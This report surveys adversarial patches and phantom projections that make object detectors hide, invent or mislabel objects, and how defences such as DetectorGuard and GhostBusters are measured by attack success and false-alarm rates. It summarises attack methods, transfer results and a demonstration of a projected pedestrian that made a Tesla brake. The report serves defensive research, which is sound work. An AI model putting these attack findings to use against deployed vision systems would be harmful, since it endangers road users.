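# Defending object detectors against adversarial patches, and what false alarms cost

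## Object detectors, adversarial patches and two kinds of false positive

An object detector is a program that locates and names the objects in an image. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs, and surveillance systems use them to find people. Modern detectors are neural networks trained on photographs in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled it. These networks can make serious errors on patterns that would not mislead a human viewer. For example, a detector can miss a person who is holding a certain printed sheet, or report a stop sign where there are only stickers on a wall. An adversarial patch is a visible region, printed or digitally inserted, with a pattern optimised to cause such errors.

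To counter adversarial patches, engineers have built defences that raise an alarm, discard a suspicious detection or mask the patch. A defence can also act when there is no attack, and the harm this causes depends on which of the detector's errors the defence is meant to correct.

### From an image to a list of boxes

For each image, a detector returns a list of boxes, each with four coordinates, a label from a fixed set of classes and a confidence score between 0 and 1. To produce this list, the network first scores thousands of candidate boxes spread over the whole image, and two filters then remove most of them.

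The first filter is the confidence threshold, which discards every box that scores below it. One pedestrian usually produces dozens of candidate boxes, so a second filter, called non-maximum suppression, removes the overlapping ones. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats the process with the highest-scoring box that remains. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A box shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of 0.5 with the original.

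The settings for both filters vary. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, give 0.5 as the typical value for both. Liu, Anguelov and colleagues (2015), in *SSD*, tested their detector with a confidence threshold of 0.01, an overlap limit of 0.45 and a cap of 200 boxes per image. A very low threshold suits a benchmark, which rewards finding every object and ranks the doubtful boxes last. A car that brakes for each reported box needs a higher one. The threshold also determines how hard it is to hide an object, because an attacker only has to push the object's confidence score below it.

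The standard accuracy figure is average precision (AP). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and AP summarises precision over all levels of recall for one class. The mean of AP over all classes is mAP. A box counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU with the true box passes a set limit. In the results that Liu and colleagues tabulate for COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes, the same Faster R-CNN detector scores 42.7 at a limit of 0.5 and 21.9 when averaged over limits from 0.5 to 0.95. The confidence threshold also affects mAP. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, measured an unattacked YOLOv3 detector at 55.4 with a threshold of 0.001 and at 40.9 with a threshold of 0.5. mAP before and after an attack is therefore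 comparable only at the same IoU limits and confidence threshold.

### Where a patch can act in each family

In *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016), Huang, Rathod and colleagues rebuilt three designs, Faster R-CNN, R-FCN and SSD, in a single framework, which makes it easy to see how much they share. Each runs the whole image through convolutional layers to produce a coarse grid of features. Each then lays reference boxes of several sizes and shapes, called anchors, over the grid and predicts a score and a position correction for every anchor. The designs differ in what they do next.

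*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector that works in two stages. In the first, a small network slides over the feature grid with nine anchor boxes at each position, roughly 20,000 in a 1,000 by 600 pixel image. It gives each box an "objectness" score, which estimates whether the box holds any object. Removing overlapping boxes at an IoU threshold of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 proposals, and the 300 with the highest scores go to the second stage. That stage cuts each proposal's features out of the grid, chooses a class and refines the box. An attacker can target either stage, but attacking the first is more thorough, because if a pedestrian's proposals fall out of the top 300, the classifier never receives them.

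R-FCN keeps the proposal stage but shares nearly all the remaining computation across proposals. Faster R-CNN, when built on a 101-layer network, runs ten layers separately for every proposal, while R-FCN runs none (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2016). Its last shared layer produces a set of score maps for each class, one for the top left of an object, one for the top centre and so on. The detector divides each proposal into matching cells, scores each cell using only its own map, and averages the cell scores to get the class score. R-FCN took 0.17 seconds per image, compared with 0.42 for Faster R-CNN, at nearly the same accuracy (76.6 against 76.4 mAP on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test). An attacker can still target the proposal stage. The scoring step is another target, since a patch that lowers the scores of a few cells also lowers the average, and no later layer can compensate.

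SSD has no proposal stage. Its 300 by 300 pixel version scores 8,732 default boxes for every class in one pass, using fine grids for small objects and coarse grids for large ones. The confidence threshold and overlap removal then act directly on those scores, including any that a patch has changed.

Li, Bian and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, attacked five versions of Faster R-CNN, which has the extra stage, and eight single-stage detectors on 2,000 COCO images. They changed only a few small areas of background, too faintly for a person to notice, so these were not visible adversarial patches. With the same underlying network (VGG-16), Faster R-CNN fell from 62.4 to 41.9 mAP and SSD, a single-stage detector, from 48.3 to 24.5. Random noise of equal strength had almost no effect. The attack both suppressed real objects and caused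 background boxes to rank above them.

Li and colleagues add that an attack which only shifts boxes does less harm to two-stage detectors, because the second stage corrects the position again. Their results with VGG-16 support this: under the shifting attack, Faster R-CNN lost 18% of its mAP and SSD lost 36%. Averaged over all the detectors they tested, though, the loss is about 30% for both two-stage and one-stage detectors, so the second stage doesn't provide reliable protection.

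Like SSD, YOLO detectors work in one pass. They divide the image into a grid, and each cell predicts a few boxes with their confidence and class. Transformer detectors, which began with DETR, drop anchors and overlap removal. Instead, each of a limited set of "queries" collects information from the image through attention, a set of weights that determines how much each location contributes. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) describes a patch that pulls the attention of all queries onto one location, so that DETR misses the remaining objects. Newer variants let each query read only a few sampled points, which defeats this attack, and *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks designed for convolutional detectors transfer poorly to transformers. Transformers are still vulnerable, however. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch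 Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured AP for people under patches meant to hide them, using eleven undefended detectors. Deformable DETR scored lowest at 4.56, against 16.59 for SSD, 46.37 for Faster R-CNN and 65.14 for YOLOv7. These figures also reflect how good each detector was to begin with, but that alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

### What the attacker wants

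A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there, and an altering attack makes it mislabel a real object. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) calls the first two "disappearance" and "creation" attacks. In its disappearance attacks, a poster or stickers on a real stop sign made a detector ignore the sign, and in its creation attacks, inconspicuous stickers made a detector report stop signs that were not there. The terms hiding and appearing come from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), which reports success rates of up to 92.4% against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN at distances from 1 to 25 metres. *TPatch* (2024) uses the term altering only for image classifiers, which label a whole picture. For detectors, *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) describes a patch that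 is placed on an object and switches the object's label.

Most defences concentrate on hiding attacks. Xiang and Mittal (2021) justify this in *DetectorGuard* with an example. A car that mistakes an oncoming car for a pedestrian still detects an obstacle and can stop, whereas a car that detects nothing cannot. The argument holds as long as both labels call for the same action, but it fails for traffic signs, where the right action depends on the label. For signs, Xiang and Mittal suggest passing the bounding box to a separate, hardened classifier.

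A phantom is a projected or displayed picture of an object, such as a stop sign shone onto a wall, that a detector reports as a real object. It has the same effect as an appearing attack, but the attacker does not need to optimise anything. The detector correctly identifies what the picture shows, but no such object is in the street. A defence that searches for the odd textures of optimised patterns may therefore miss phantoms.

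### The patch in symbols

Putting a patch into an image means replacing some pixels and leaving the others alone. In the notation of Xiang and Mittal, slightly simplified:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here x is the clean image, p holds the patch's pixels, and m is a mask of the same width and height as the image, equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term keeps the original image outside the patch, and the second adds the patch. Some papers, including *ObjectSeeker* (2022), define the mask the other way round, with zeros inside the patch. A patch pixel can be any valid colour, however much it differs from the pixel it replaces.

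Lee and Kolter found that an earlier attack, DPatch, did not keep its pixels within the valid colour range, so the patch could not have been printed. Once they enforced the range, DPatch lowered YOLOv3's mAP only from 55.4 to 39.6 at a threshold of 0.001. Their own method pastes the patch into training images at random positions, sizes, angles and brightness levels, and adjusts its pixels to increase the detector's average error across these variations. That patch lowered mAP to 13.8 at the same threshold. At 0.5, the threshold normally used for live video, it lowered mAP from 40.9 to 7.2.

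Lee and Kolter's patch was placed at random in the image and could hide objects it did not touch. This is possible because each position in the detector's feature grid is influenced by a large area of the image, called its receptive field. For Faster R-CNN with VGG-16, the receptive field is 228 pixels wide, and neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart. A patch 32 pixels wide can therefore influence a block of about 17 by 17 positions. In a 1,000 by 600 pixel image, that is about 12% of the grid, although the patch covers less than 0.2% of the pixels. The influence fades with distance and does not guarantee control over what the detector reports. When Lee and Kolter printed their patch and held it in front of a webcam, it was weaker against distant objects and failed against those the detector had found with high confidence.

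A patch can also be placed on the camera lens instead of in the scene. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) did this with a translucent pattern. It prevented the detection of 42.27% of stop signs, while the detector still found nearly 80% of the other objects.

### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and can do, and a defence's results apply only to attackers who fit it. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full knowledge of the detector and can compute how each patch pixel changes its output. Zheng and colleagues test in this setting because it is the worst case. Yan and colleagues instead assume an attacker who sees only the detector's final output and knows nothing about its design or training data.

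In between, an attacker can optimise a patch on other detectors and hope that it transfers. The faint background changes of Li and colleagues hardly transferred between detector families. Those made for Faster R-CNN lowered SSD only from 48.3 to 46.7 mAP. Visible patches transfer better. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together and placed it on every object in COCO images. The patch cut SSD, which was not used in the optimisation, to 32.08 mAP, compared with 52.07 for a plain white patch in the same place. The white patch is needed as a control because any patch covers part of the object and lowers accuracy somewhat. Keeping the detector's weights secret is thus weak protection against a visible patch.

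An attacker who knows the detector may still not know the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, and testing a defence only against attacks designed without that knowledge is an easy test.

Patch attacks also differ in the patch's location and size. Xiang and Mittal distinguish patches over the victim object, close to it and far from it. In practice, this separates an attacker who can reach the stop sign from one who can only put up a poster across the road. *ObjectSeeker* uses the same division, assumes a single patch, and evaluates sizes such as 2% of the image's pixels over the object or 1% far from it. Lee and Kolter's patches took up roughly 4 to 8% of the image, so a guarantee for 1% patches does not cover them.

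### Two meanings of "false positive"

In the literature on object detectors, a false positive is a box that marks an absent object, gives a real object the wrong label, or is badly placed. In the literature on defences, it is a clean case that the defence flags as an attack. Papers use the same terms for both. When Ren and colleagues write that overlap removal "may reduce false alarms", they mean wrong boxes from the detector. In this report, "false alarm" always means a clean case that the defence flags as an attack.

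The distinction matters in practice because the two errors can have opposite effects. A validation module such as GhostBusters is meant to remove the detector's false positives by rejecting detections it classifies as fake. If it wrongly rejects a real stop sign, the car drives on as if the sign were not there. The defence's false positive then makes the system miss an object, which is also the aim of a hiding attack.

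DetectorGuard instead compares the detector's boxes with a separate map of where objects seem to be, and raises an alert when the map shows an object that no box accounts for. A false alarm here is an alert about an empty stretch of road. If the car responds by braking, it does so unnecessarily, much as it would for a phantom object.

| Kind of defence | A false alarm means | A missed attack means |
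|---|---|---|
| Rejects detections that look fake | A real object is ignored | The car reacts to a fake object |
| Alerts to objects that may be hidden | The car reacts to nothing | A real object stays hidden |

The effect of a 1% false alarm rate therefore depends on the kind of defence. A defence against fake signs may lose one real sign in a hundred. On a motorway, a false alarm from a defence against patches that hide objects could make the car stop suddenly in front of following traffic. Defences that erase suspected patches from the image do not fit neatly into either category. Erasing clean background may not affect detection, but erasing a region that contains a pedestrian hides the pedestrian from the detector.

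## Measuring attack success and false alarms

Judging a defence takes at least four measurements, all for the same attack goal: the detector's performance on clean images and under attack, each with and without the defence. Comparing the two clean results shows how much performance is lost by adding the defence when there is no attack, and comparing the two attacked results shows how much is gained when there is one.

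Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) report all four in *DISPATCH* for patches that hide people. They pasted a patch on every person in 288 test photographs and scored Faster R-CNN by mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The detector alone scored 96.3 on clean images and 51.0 under attack. With their own defence, which redraws suspicious regions with a generative model, it scored 96.5 and 93.2. With the defence from *Segment and Complete* (2021), which finds patches with a separate network and masks them, it scored 94.2 and 59.7, a loss of 2.1 points on clean images and a gain of 8.7 under attack. With ObjectSeeker it scored 88.6 and 18.4, much worse under attack than with no defence. ObjectSeeker assumes a single patch per image, and most of these photographs contained several.

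Everything except the defence has to stay the same across the four runs: the photographs, the patches, the detector's weights, the confidence threshold and the IoU limit. Zheng and colleagues found that earlier studies used different parameters, attack methods and patch placements, which makes their results hard to compare.

### What counts as a successful attack

For appearing attacks, most defence papers borrow a rule from *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), which optimised 60 patches to make Faster R-CNN, SSD or RetinaNet (another one-stage detector) report one of ten everyday objects, such as an apple, a bottle or a person. Twenty volunteers photographed the printed patches in public places, indoors and out, at whatever distances and angles they liked. The resulting dataset, also called APRICOT, has 1,011 photographs, with 873 in the test set and 138 in a development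 set. Each photograph contains one patch, which usually fills about 2% of the picture.

Under the APRICOT rule, a patch succeeds if the detector returns at least one box that has a confidence above 0.30 and an IoU of at least 0.10 with the patch. Boxes more than twice the size of the patch don't count, so that detecting a bench with a patch lying on it isn't scored as a success. The IoU limit is low because a patch often sets off a cluster of small boxes. Raising it to 0.50 made little difference. The confidence threshold of 0.30 was the default in the software library that supplied the detectors. The success rate is the share of photographed patches that succeed.

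The rule has an untargeted version, which counts any label, and a targeted version, which counts only the label the attacker chose. Patches optimised against Faster R-CNN and photographed in the real world fooled that detector 43% of the time under the untargeted version and 17% under the targeted one. Round patches were often detected as doughnuts and square ones as kites, so the untargeted rate probably includes some boxes that any brightly printed disc or square would cause.

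Success rates reported on APRICOT can therefore look very different. *Segment and Complete* reports that its defence cut the rate from 7.97% to 2.17% on the development set. Ma and colleagues, who averaged three detectors on the test set, report a cut from 42.4% to 24.8%. The photographs differ, but most of the gap arises because the first pair of rates uses the targeted version of the success rule and the second uses the untargeted version. Ma and colleagues' targeted rates were 8.2% and 1.3%. Results don't always reproduce even under the same version. For Faster R-CNN without a defence, Ma and colleagues measured the same targeted rate as Braunegg and colleagues, 17%, but an untargeted rate of 59% instead of 43%. This could be because Ma and colleagues used a different implementation of the detector, or because their statement of the rule leaves out the limit on large boxes.

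Definitions of success vary more for hiding attacks. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, study attacks on objects such as stop signs, and count a frame as a success if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or places its box badly. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) uses a stricter definition. The attack fails if any predicted box overlaps the object even slightly, on the reasoning that a car that perceives part of a pedestrian can still react. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, require the detector's confidence in its original top class to fall by at least 0.25 and end at 0.10 or below. A patch that lowers the confidence for a bicycle from 0.95 to 0.20 fails this test, although a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would no longer report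 the bicycle.

Ma and colleagues lean the other way when they test a printed patch on video. They count a person as hidden unless some box has a confidence above 0.9 and an IoU above 0.5 with the person. By this rule, the patch hid its wearer from YOLOv3 in 99% of indoor frames and from Faster R-CNN in 42%. They chose 0.9 because the people in their videos are in plain view and should score highly. But the rule counts a person detected at 0.85 as hidden, even though a system running at a threshold of 0.5 would report that person.

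All these rates change with the confidence threshold, so they describe a deployed system only if they are measured at the threshold that system uses. If that threshold is unknown, a reasonable substitute is the method in *REAP* (2022), a benchmark that renders patches onto traffic signs in real street photographs. *REAP* uses the threshold that gives the best F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, on a separate set of images.

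| Work | Attack succeeds if | Rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Braunegg and colleagues | A box has confidence above 0.30 and IoU of at least 0.10 with the patch | Photographed patches |
| *REAP* | The sign is missed or mislabelled | Signs found when clean |
| Wu and colleagues | The object is missed, mislabelled or badly located | Frames |
| *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* | No predicted box overlaps the object | Images |
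| MohajerAnsari and colleagues | Top-class confidence falls by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or below | Images |
| Ma and colleagues, printed patch | No box has confidence above 0.9 and IoU above 0.5 with the person | Frames |

A single rate can also combine errors that call for different responses. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) reports separate figures for real objects that no box covers, boxes that cover no real object, and boxes with the wrong label. Separate figures are useful because a defence can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. For example, Wu and colleagues point out that lowering the confidence threshold recovers hidden objects but produces more false boxes.

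### The denominator

*REAP* defines the attack success rate over the signs that the detector finds when they are clean:

ASR = (signs found when clean but missed or mislabelled under attack) ÷ (signs found when clean)

It also gives the false negative rate, the share of all signs that the detector misses. In the version of the benchmark that sorts signs into 11 groups by shape and size, a patch 10 inches square gave Faster R-CNN an ASR of 39.2% and a false negative rate of 50.5%. The false negative rate is higher mainly because the detector missed 20.2% of the signs even without a patch.

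Suppose a test has 1,000 signs and the detector finds 900 of them when they are clean. Under attack, it finds 270 of those 900 and none of the other 100. The attack has removed 630 signs, so the ASR is 630 ÷ 900, or 70%. Over all 1,000 signs, the detector now misses 730, or 73%. Subtracting the 10% it missed without the attack leaves 63 percentage points. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, call this last figure the attack gain and recommend it for hiding attacks, since detectors miss objects in difficult views even without a patch.

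The choice matters more once there is a defence to judge, because a defence can change the denominator. Here are two invented defences on the same 1,000 signs, again assuming that no sign missed when clean turns up under attack:

| | Found when clean | Still found under attack | ASR, over signs found when clean | Missed under attack, over all signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 900 | 270 | 70% | 73% |
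| Defence A | 880 | 704 | 20% | 29.6% |
| Defence B | 300 | 285 | 5% | 71.5% |

Defence B throws away most of the signs and keeps the few that are too conspicuous to hide, which makes it look four times as good as defence A by ASR. An ASR should therefore always appear next to the clean recall (the share of objects found on clean images) or be calculated with a denominator that stays the same for every defence.

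ASR also cannot fall below zero, so it cannot show when a patch makes detection better. *REAP* includes a transformer detector, DINO, that had been trained on attacked images. It missed 6.1% of signs without a patch and only 1.1% with one. *REAP* suggests that the detector had overfitted to patches, so that a patch helped it find the sign. Its ASR of 0.1% looks like excellent robustness, but its attack gain of minus 5 points shows that it missed fewer signs when a patch was present.

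The mix of test images also affects the rate. *REAP* compared its street photographs with the older practice of pasting a synthetic sign onto random backgrounds. With the same small patch and Faster R-CNN, the ASR was 73.1% on the synthetic signs and 39.2% on the photographs. Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and photographed them from many positions. They attacked an image classifier rather than a detector, but the mix of test images matters for both. From less than a metre away, the patch succeeded in 62.57% of photographs taken within 15 degrees of head-on and in 0.19% of those taken at 45 degrees or more to the side. The overall rate of 45.26% depends on where the photographs were taken from, so Yuan and Zhang report success separately for each range of distance and angle.

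A patch on a road sign stays in view for many frames, and an attacker may need only some of them. *TPatch* reports the highest success rate over any 150 consecutive frames in its road tests, which was 100% for hiding attacks and 86.4% for appearing attacks. At 30 frames a second, that window lasts five seconds, which is long enough to matter to a moving car. But this is a worst-case measure, so a patch that works for only those five seconds of the approach still scores 100%.

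### Average precision and alerts

Many papers report the fall in AP instead of, or along with, a success rate. AP needs no definition of success and, because it covers every recall level, no choice of confidence threshold. For appearing attacks, Ma and colleagues treat the patch as an object to be found, so a lower AP means a better defence. But AP includes thresholds at which no real system would run, so two defences with equal AP can leave different numbers of pedestrians undetected at the threshold a car uses. Zheng and colleagues report both AP and ASR in their benchmark of defences, after finding that how accurately a defence locates patches is a poor guide to how well the detector recovers.

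Defences that raise alerts need a different rule for counting attack successes, because they don't change the detector's boxes. Xiang and Mittal count an object as protected by DetectorGuard if the detector finds it on the clean image and, under attack, the system either detects part of it or raises an alert. In the invented example, suppose an alerting defence flags 567 of the 630 signs that the patch hides. The detector still misses 630 of the 900 signs, so the ASR by detection alone is 70%. If an alert counts as a successful defence, 63 signs are lost and the ASR is 7%.

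The lower figure is fair if the system can use an alert, for example by handing control back to the driver. In a driverless car, whether it is fair depends on how the car responds to the alert. Counting every alert as a failed attack also favours defences that raise alerts indiscriminately, since one that raised an alert on every image would have an ASR of 0%. An ASR calculated this way can't be interpreted without the false alarm rate.

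### Harm on clean images

Papers calculate false alarm rates in different ways. Xiang and Mittal report the percentage of clean images on which DetectorGuard raises an alert. A defence that checks each detection separately has a rate per object, which looks smaller for the same number of false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of objects, about 10% of street scenes with ten objects will contain a false alarm.

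The gap is wider with smaller units. In one experiment, Braunegg and colleagues resized each photograph to 600 by 600 pixels, cut it into windows of 32 by 32 pixels, and tried to tell which windows contained part of a patch. That makes about 350 windows per photograph if they don't overlap, so a false alarm rate of 1% per window would mean three or four flagged windows in an average clean image. The method tended to flag natural textures such as foliage, so a camera on a tree-lined road would produce far more false alarms than average.

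For defences that erase suspected patches, the false alarm rate is naturally measured in pixels, as the share of clean pixels that the defence marks as part of a patch. This average does not show where the errors fall. In an image of 416 by 416 pixels, 1% is about 1,730 pixels, which do no harm if they are scattered over the sky but could cover a pedestrian 24 pixels wide and 72 tall if they are all in one place.

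An engineer usually wants to know the number of false alarms per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1% per image gives 1,080 flagged images an hour. Neighbouring frames look alike, so flagged images come in runs and there are fewer separate incidents. Counting those incidents requires a test on continuous video, but most of the papers use collections of unrelated photographs.

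A defence that alters the image may never raise an alarm, but the harm it does shows up as lower AP on clean images. Wu and colleagues measured this for Local Gradient Smoothing, which blurs high-contrast areas. On clean COCO images, YOLO's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell from 56.2 to 47.2. Precision fell from 66.6% to 61.3% and recall from 51.5% to 43.6%, so most of the damage was missed objects. A single summary figure may not show the whole effect. On average across three detectors, Ma and colleagues' defence raised clean mAP at the same threshold from 93.9 to 95.1, but average recall, which also covers stricter thresholds, fell from 71.8 to 70.5. The defence may leave people easy to find but make their boxes slightly less accurate.

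Defences also add delay. Times in seconds depend heavily on the hardware and software. For PAD, a defence that relies on a large segmentation model, Zheng and colleagues measured about 30 seconds per image and Ma and colleagues more than a minute. Wu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by dividing each defence's time by the time the undefended detector takes on the same machine. Their own defence has a mode that starts extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly vanishes. It takes 1.03 times as long as the plain detector when nothing is wrong, and 5.08 times as long on average under attack. Timing such a defence only on clean images therefore understates its delay under attack, when delay matters most.

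### Why a false alarm rate needs a recall figure

Because DetectorGuard checks its map of likely objects against the detector's boxes, its false alarm rate depends on how many boxes the detector returns. With a high confidence threshold, the detector discards doubtful boxes, including some around real objects. The map still shows those objects but no box matches them, so the defence raises an alert on an image with no attack. Lowering the threshold restores the boxes and stops these alerts. The false alarm rate therefore varies with the detector's threshold even when the defence's own settings are fixed.

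Xiang and Mittal report false alarm rates by clean recall rather than by confidence threshold, because a confidence of 0.5 means different things in different detectors. Their FAR@0.8 is the false alarm rate at the confidence threshold where clean recall is 80%. Two rates are comparable only if the number after the @ is the same. Xiang and Mittal use 0.8 for two of their datasets but 0.6 for COCO, where objects are harder to find.

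For defences that check individual detections, the confidence threshold determines how many boxes they examine. Braunegg and colleagues tested two methods of recognising boxes caused by patches, and considered only boxes with a confidence above 0.3. A lower threshold would have given the methods more boxes to examine, many of them doubtful, and so more opportunities for a false alarm.

Xiang and Mittal also count false alerts against AP. DetectorGuard outputs no boxes when it raises an alert, so they score a clean image with a false alert as if the detector had missed every object in it. Suppose 1,000 clean images contain 3,000 objects and the detector finds 2,400, a recall of 80%. If 4% of the images raise false alerts, and these images are typical, the system loses 96 of those 2,400 detections. Recall drops to 76.8%, while precision hardly changes because the flagged images lose their wrong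 boxes along with their correct ones.

This apparently heavy penalty barely changes AP. With a YOLOv4 detector on PASCAL VOC, DetectorGuard had an FAR@0.8 of 4.0% but lost only 0.5 points of AP, probably because AP covers every level of recall. Lowering the confidence threshold a little recovers the 3.2 points of recall lost in the example and reduces the number of alerts, while precision stays high. AP falls mainly by the recall that no threshold can recover. A car runs at one threshold and gets the alerts that go with it, so a small loss of AP is not evidence that false alarms are rare.

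### True positives, ROC curves and AUC

Most defences that raise alarms score each case and compare the score with a decision threshold. Running such a defence on attacks and clean cases gives its true positive rate, which is the share of attacks flagged, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of clean cases flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Published true positive rates can be misread for two reasons. Some papers on detectors use the term for the share of real objects that the detector finds, rather than the share of attacks flagged. The rate may also leave out attacks that failed. When Braunegg and colleagues tested their two methods of checking boxes, the detector had returned 4,428 boxes on the test photographs, 273 of them caused by patches. The true positive rate is a share of those 273, so it excludes patches that produced no box. That is reasonable for a method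 that judges boxes, but the rate is not the share of all patches found.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false alarm rate at every decision threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means some threshold separates attacks from clean cases perfectly.

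Defences with the same high AUC can differ greatly in how many false alarms they raise. Consider two invented defences, each with an AUC of 0.99. The first scores 99% of attacks above every clean image and the other 1% below every clean image, so its operator can catch 99% of attacks with no false alarms. The second scores 1% of clean images above every attack and the other 99% below every attack, so no threshold catches even one attack without flagging at least 1% of clean images. At 30 images a second, that is 1,080 clean images flagged an hour, which probably makes the second defence unusable in a car.

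This happens because the AUC weights every part of the false alarm axis equally, while a working system can use only the far left of it. To flag no more than one clean image an hour at 30 images a second, a defence needs a false alarm rate below about 0.001%. That range is a hundred-thousandth of the plot's width. The true positive rate at a stated false alarm rate, including its unit, is more useful for choosing a defence.

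The AUC also doesn't reflect how rare attacks are. *Phantom of the Masquerade* (2026) tests an intrusion detector for the network that carries messages between a car's components. For two of its attacks, the AUCs differed by 0.168, but the areas under their precision-recall curves, which plot the share of alarms that are genuine against the share of attacks caught, differed by 0.777. Attacks made up between 5.4% and 31.0% of the data, depending on the test. Rarer attacks lower precision without changing the ROC curve, and attacks on public roads are much rarer than 5.4%.

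Very low false alarm rates are also difficult to measure. The lowest nonzero rate a test on 5,000 clean images can show is 0.02%, which is one image. If the defence flags none of them, the usual 95% confidence bound still allows a true rate of up to about 0.06%. At 30 images a second, a rate of 0.06% is roughly 65 false alarms an hour.

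## Validation modules that check each detection

A validation module checks the detector's reports one object at a time, using the pixels in and around each object. The detector needs no retraining, and because the module only has to check objects that the detector has already located, it can be small and fast. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, introduced the best-known example, GhostBusters, which checks traffic signs. (An ADAS is an advanced driver-assistance system, such as automatic braking or Tesla's Autopilot.)

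### The phantoms that stopped a Tesla

GhostBusters is a response to phantoms. In one demonstration, Nassi and colleagues projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla Model X towards it with cruise control set to 18 miles an hour. The car showed a pedestrian on its dashboard and braked to 14 miles an hour, although its radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected a solid object there. On the project's website, they suggest that Tesla follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and trusts the camera even when the other sensors disagree. This is a guess about Tesla's software, but such a policy would make sense, since a car that braked only when two sensors agreed would sometimes fail to brake for a real person.

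A phantom can also be too brief for a driver to notice. To find out how long a phantom must appear for the car to detect it, Nassi and colleagues put a white screen two metres in front of the car and projected a stop sign at 24 frames a second. They made 24 videos, the first showing the sign for one frame (about 41 milliseconds) in each second, the next for two consecutive frames, and so on up to a full second. The car detected every sign shown for longer than 416 milliseconds (ten frames). If each video played once, that was 105 signs out of 105. The conditions were ideal, so a sign further away might have to be shown for longer.

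They then showed a phantom stop sign for 500 milliseconds in one corner of a McDonald's advertisement. The advertisement played on a closed campus road, on a 42-inch television standing in for a digital billboard. Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. The project's website describes the same result with a sign that lasted only 125 milliseconds, so a phantom can work at durations shorter than the 416 milliseconds beyond which detection became reliable in the screen test. The team also got false notifications from a second commercial system, the Mobileye 630.

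If the car ignored anything visible for less than half a second, it would react later to real objects, and an attacker could still fool it by showing the phantom for longer. At 108 kilometres an hour, the car travels 15 metres in half a second.

### How GhostBusters checks a sign

*Protecting Autonomous Cars from Phantom Attacks* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2023) lists seven properties that can reveal a phantom: size, viewing angle, focus, context, surface, lighting and depth. GhostBusters uses the last four, with a separate convolutional network for each. *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), a US patent application on the technique, explains how to prepare the four inputs.

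The context network receives a crop around the sign that covers about a ninth of the camera frame. The software shrinks the crop to 128 by 128 pixels and blanks out a central square of 45 by 45, which removes the sign. The remaining surroundings show whether a sign would make sense there, for example on a post rather than in the sky.

The surface network receives a tight colour crop of the sign. A sign projected onto a wall or a hedge shows the texture of the bricks or leaves. The light network receives the same crop with each pixel reduced to the highest of its red, green and blue values. It learns the difference between light reflected from a painted sign and light from a projector.

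The depth network uses optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each part of the image has moved between two consecutive frames. As the car drives forward, nearby things shift more than distant ones, so the flow contains information about depth even though there is only one camera. The software converts the flow into a picture, with colour showing direction and brightness showing speed, and passes it to the network.

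Each network learns to classify its input as real or phantom. GhostBusters then joins the four networks' embeddings, which are the numbers from an inner layer of each network, and feeds them to a fifth network, the combiner, instead of counting votes. An embedding carries more detail than a yes or no, so the combiner can learn which combinations of evidence matter. Nassi and colleagues used separate networks because they expected a single one to rely on the most obvious cue, brightness, and to fail when brightness did not distinguish real objects from phantoms.

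The whole module has about a million parameters and took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a graphics card. Nassi and colleagues measured that time on batches of 500 signs, so a car with two signs in view would probably spend longer on each.

The module sends its result to the software that decides how the car should act. In the patent application's design, that software follows rules and need not delete a sign that fails the check. For instance, the car could slow down without stopping. The harm from a false alarm depends on both the module and these rules.

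### What each network contributes

Nassi and colleagues collected their data with a dashboard camera. They filmed real signs while driving around a city at night, and phantoms while driving past signs projected onto nine surfaces. According to the patent application, they projected 40 types of sign. A Faster R-CNN sign detector then located and cropped the signs in both sets of video, giving 20,432 images for training and 5,108 for testing.

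The context network needed a third set, of 20,658 road images with the centre blanked out. The blank covered a real sign in some images and a place without one in the others.

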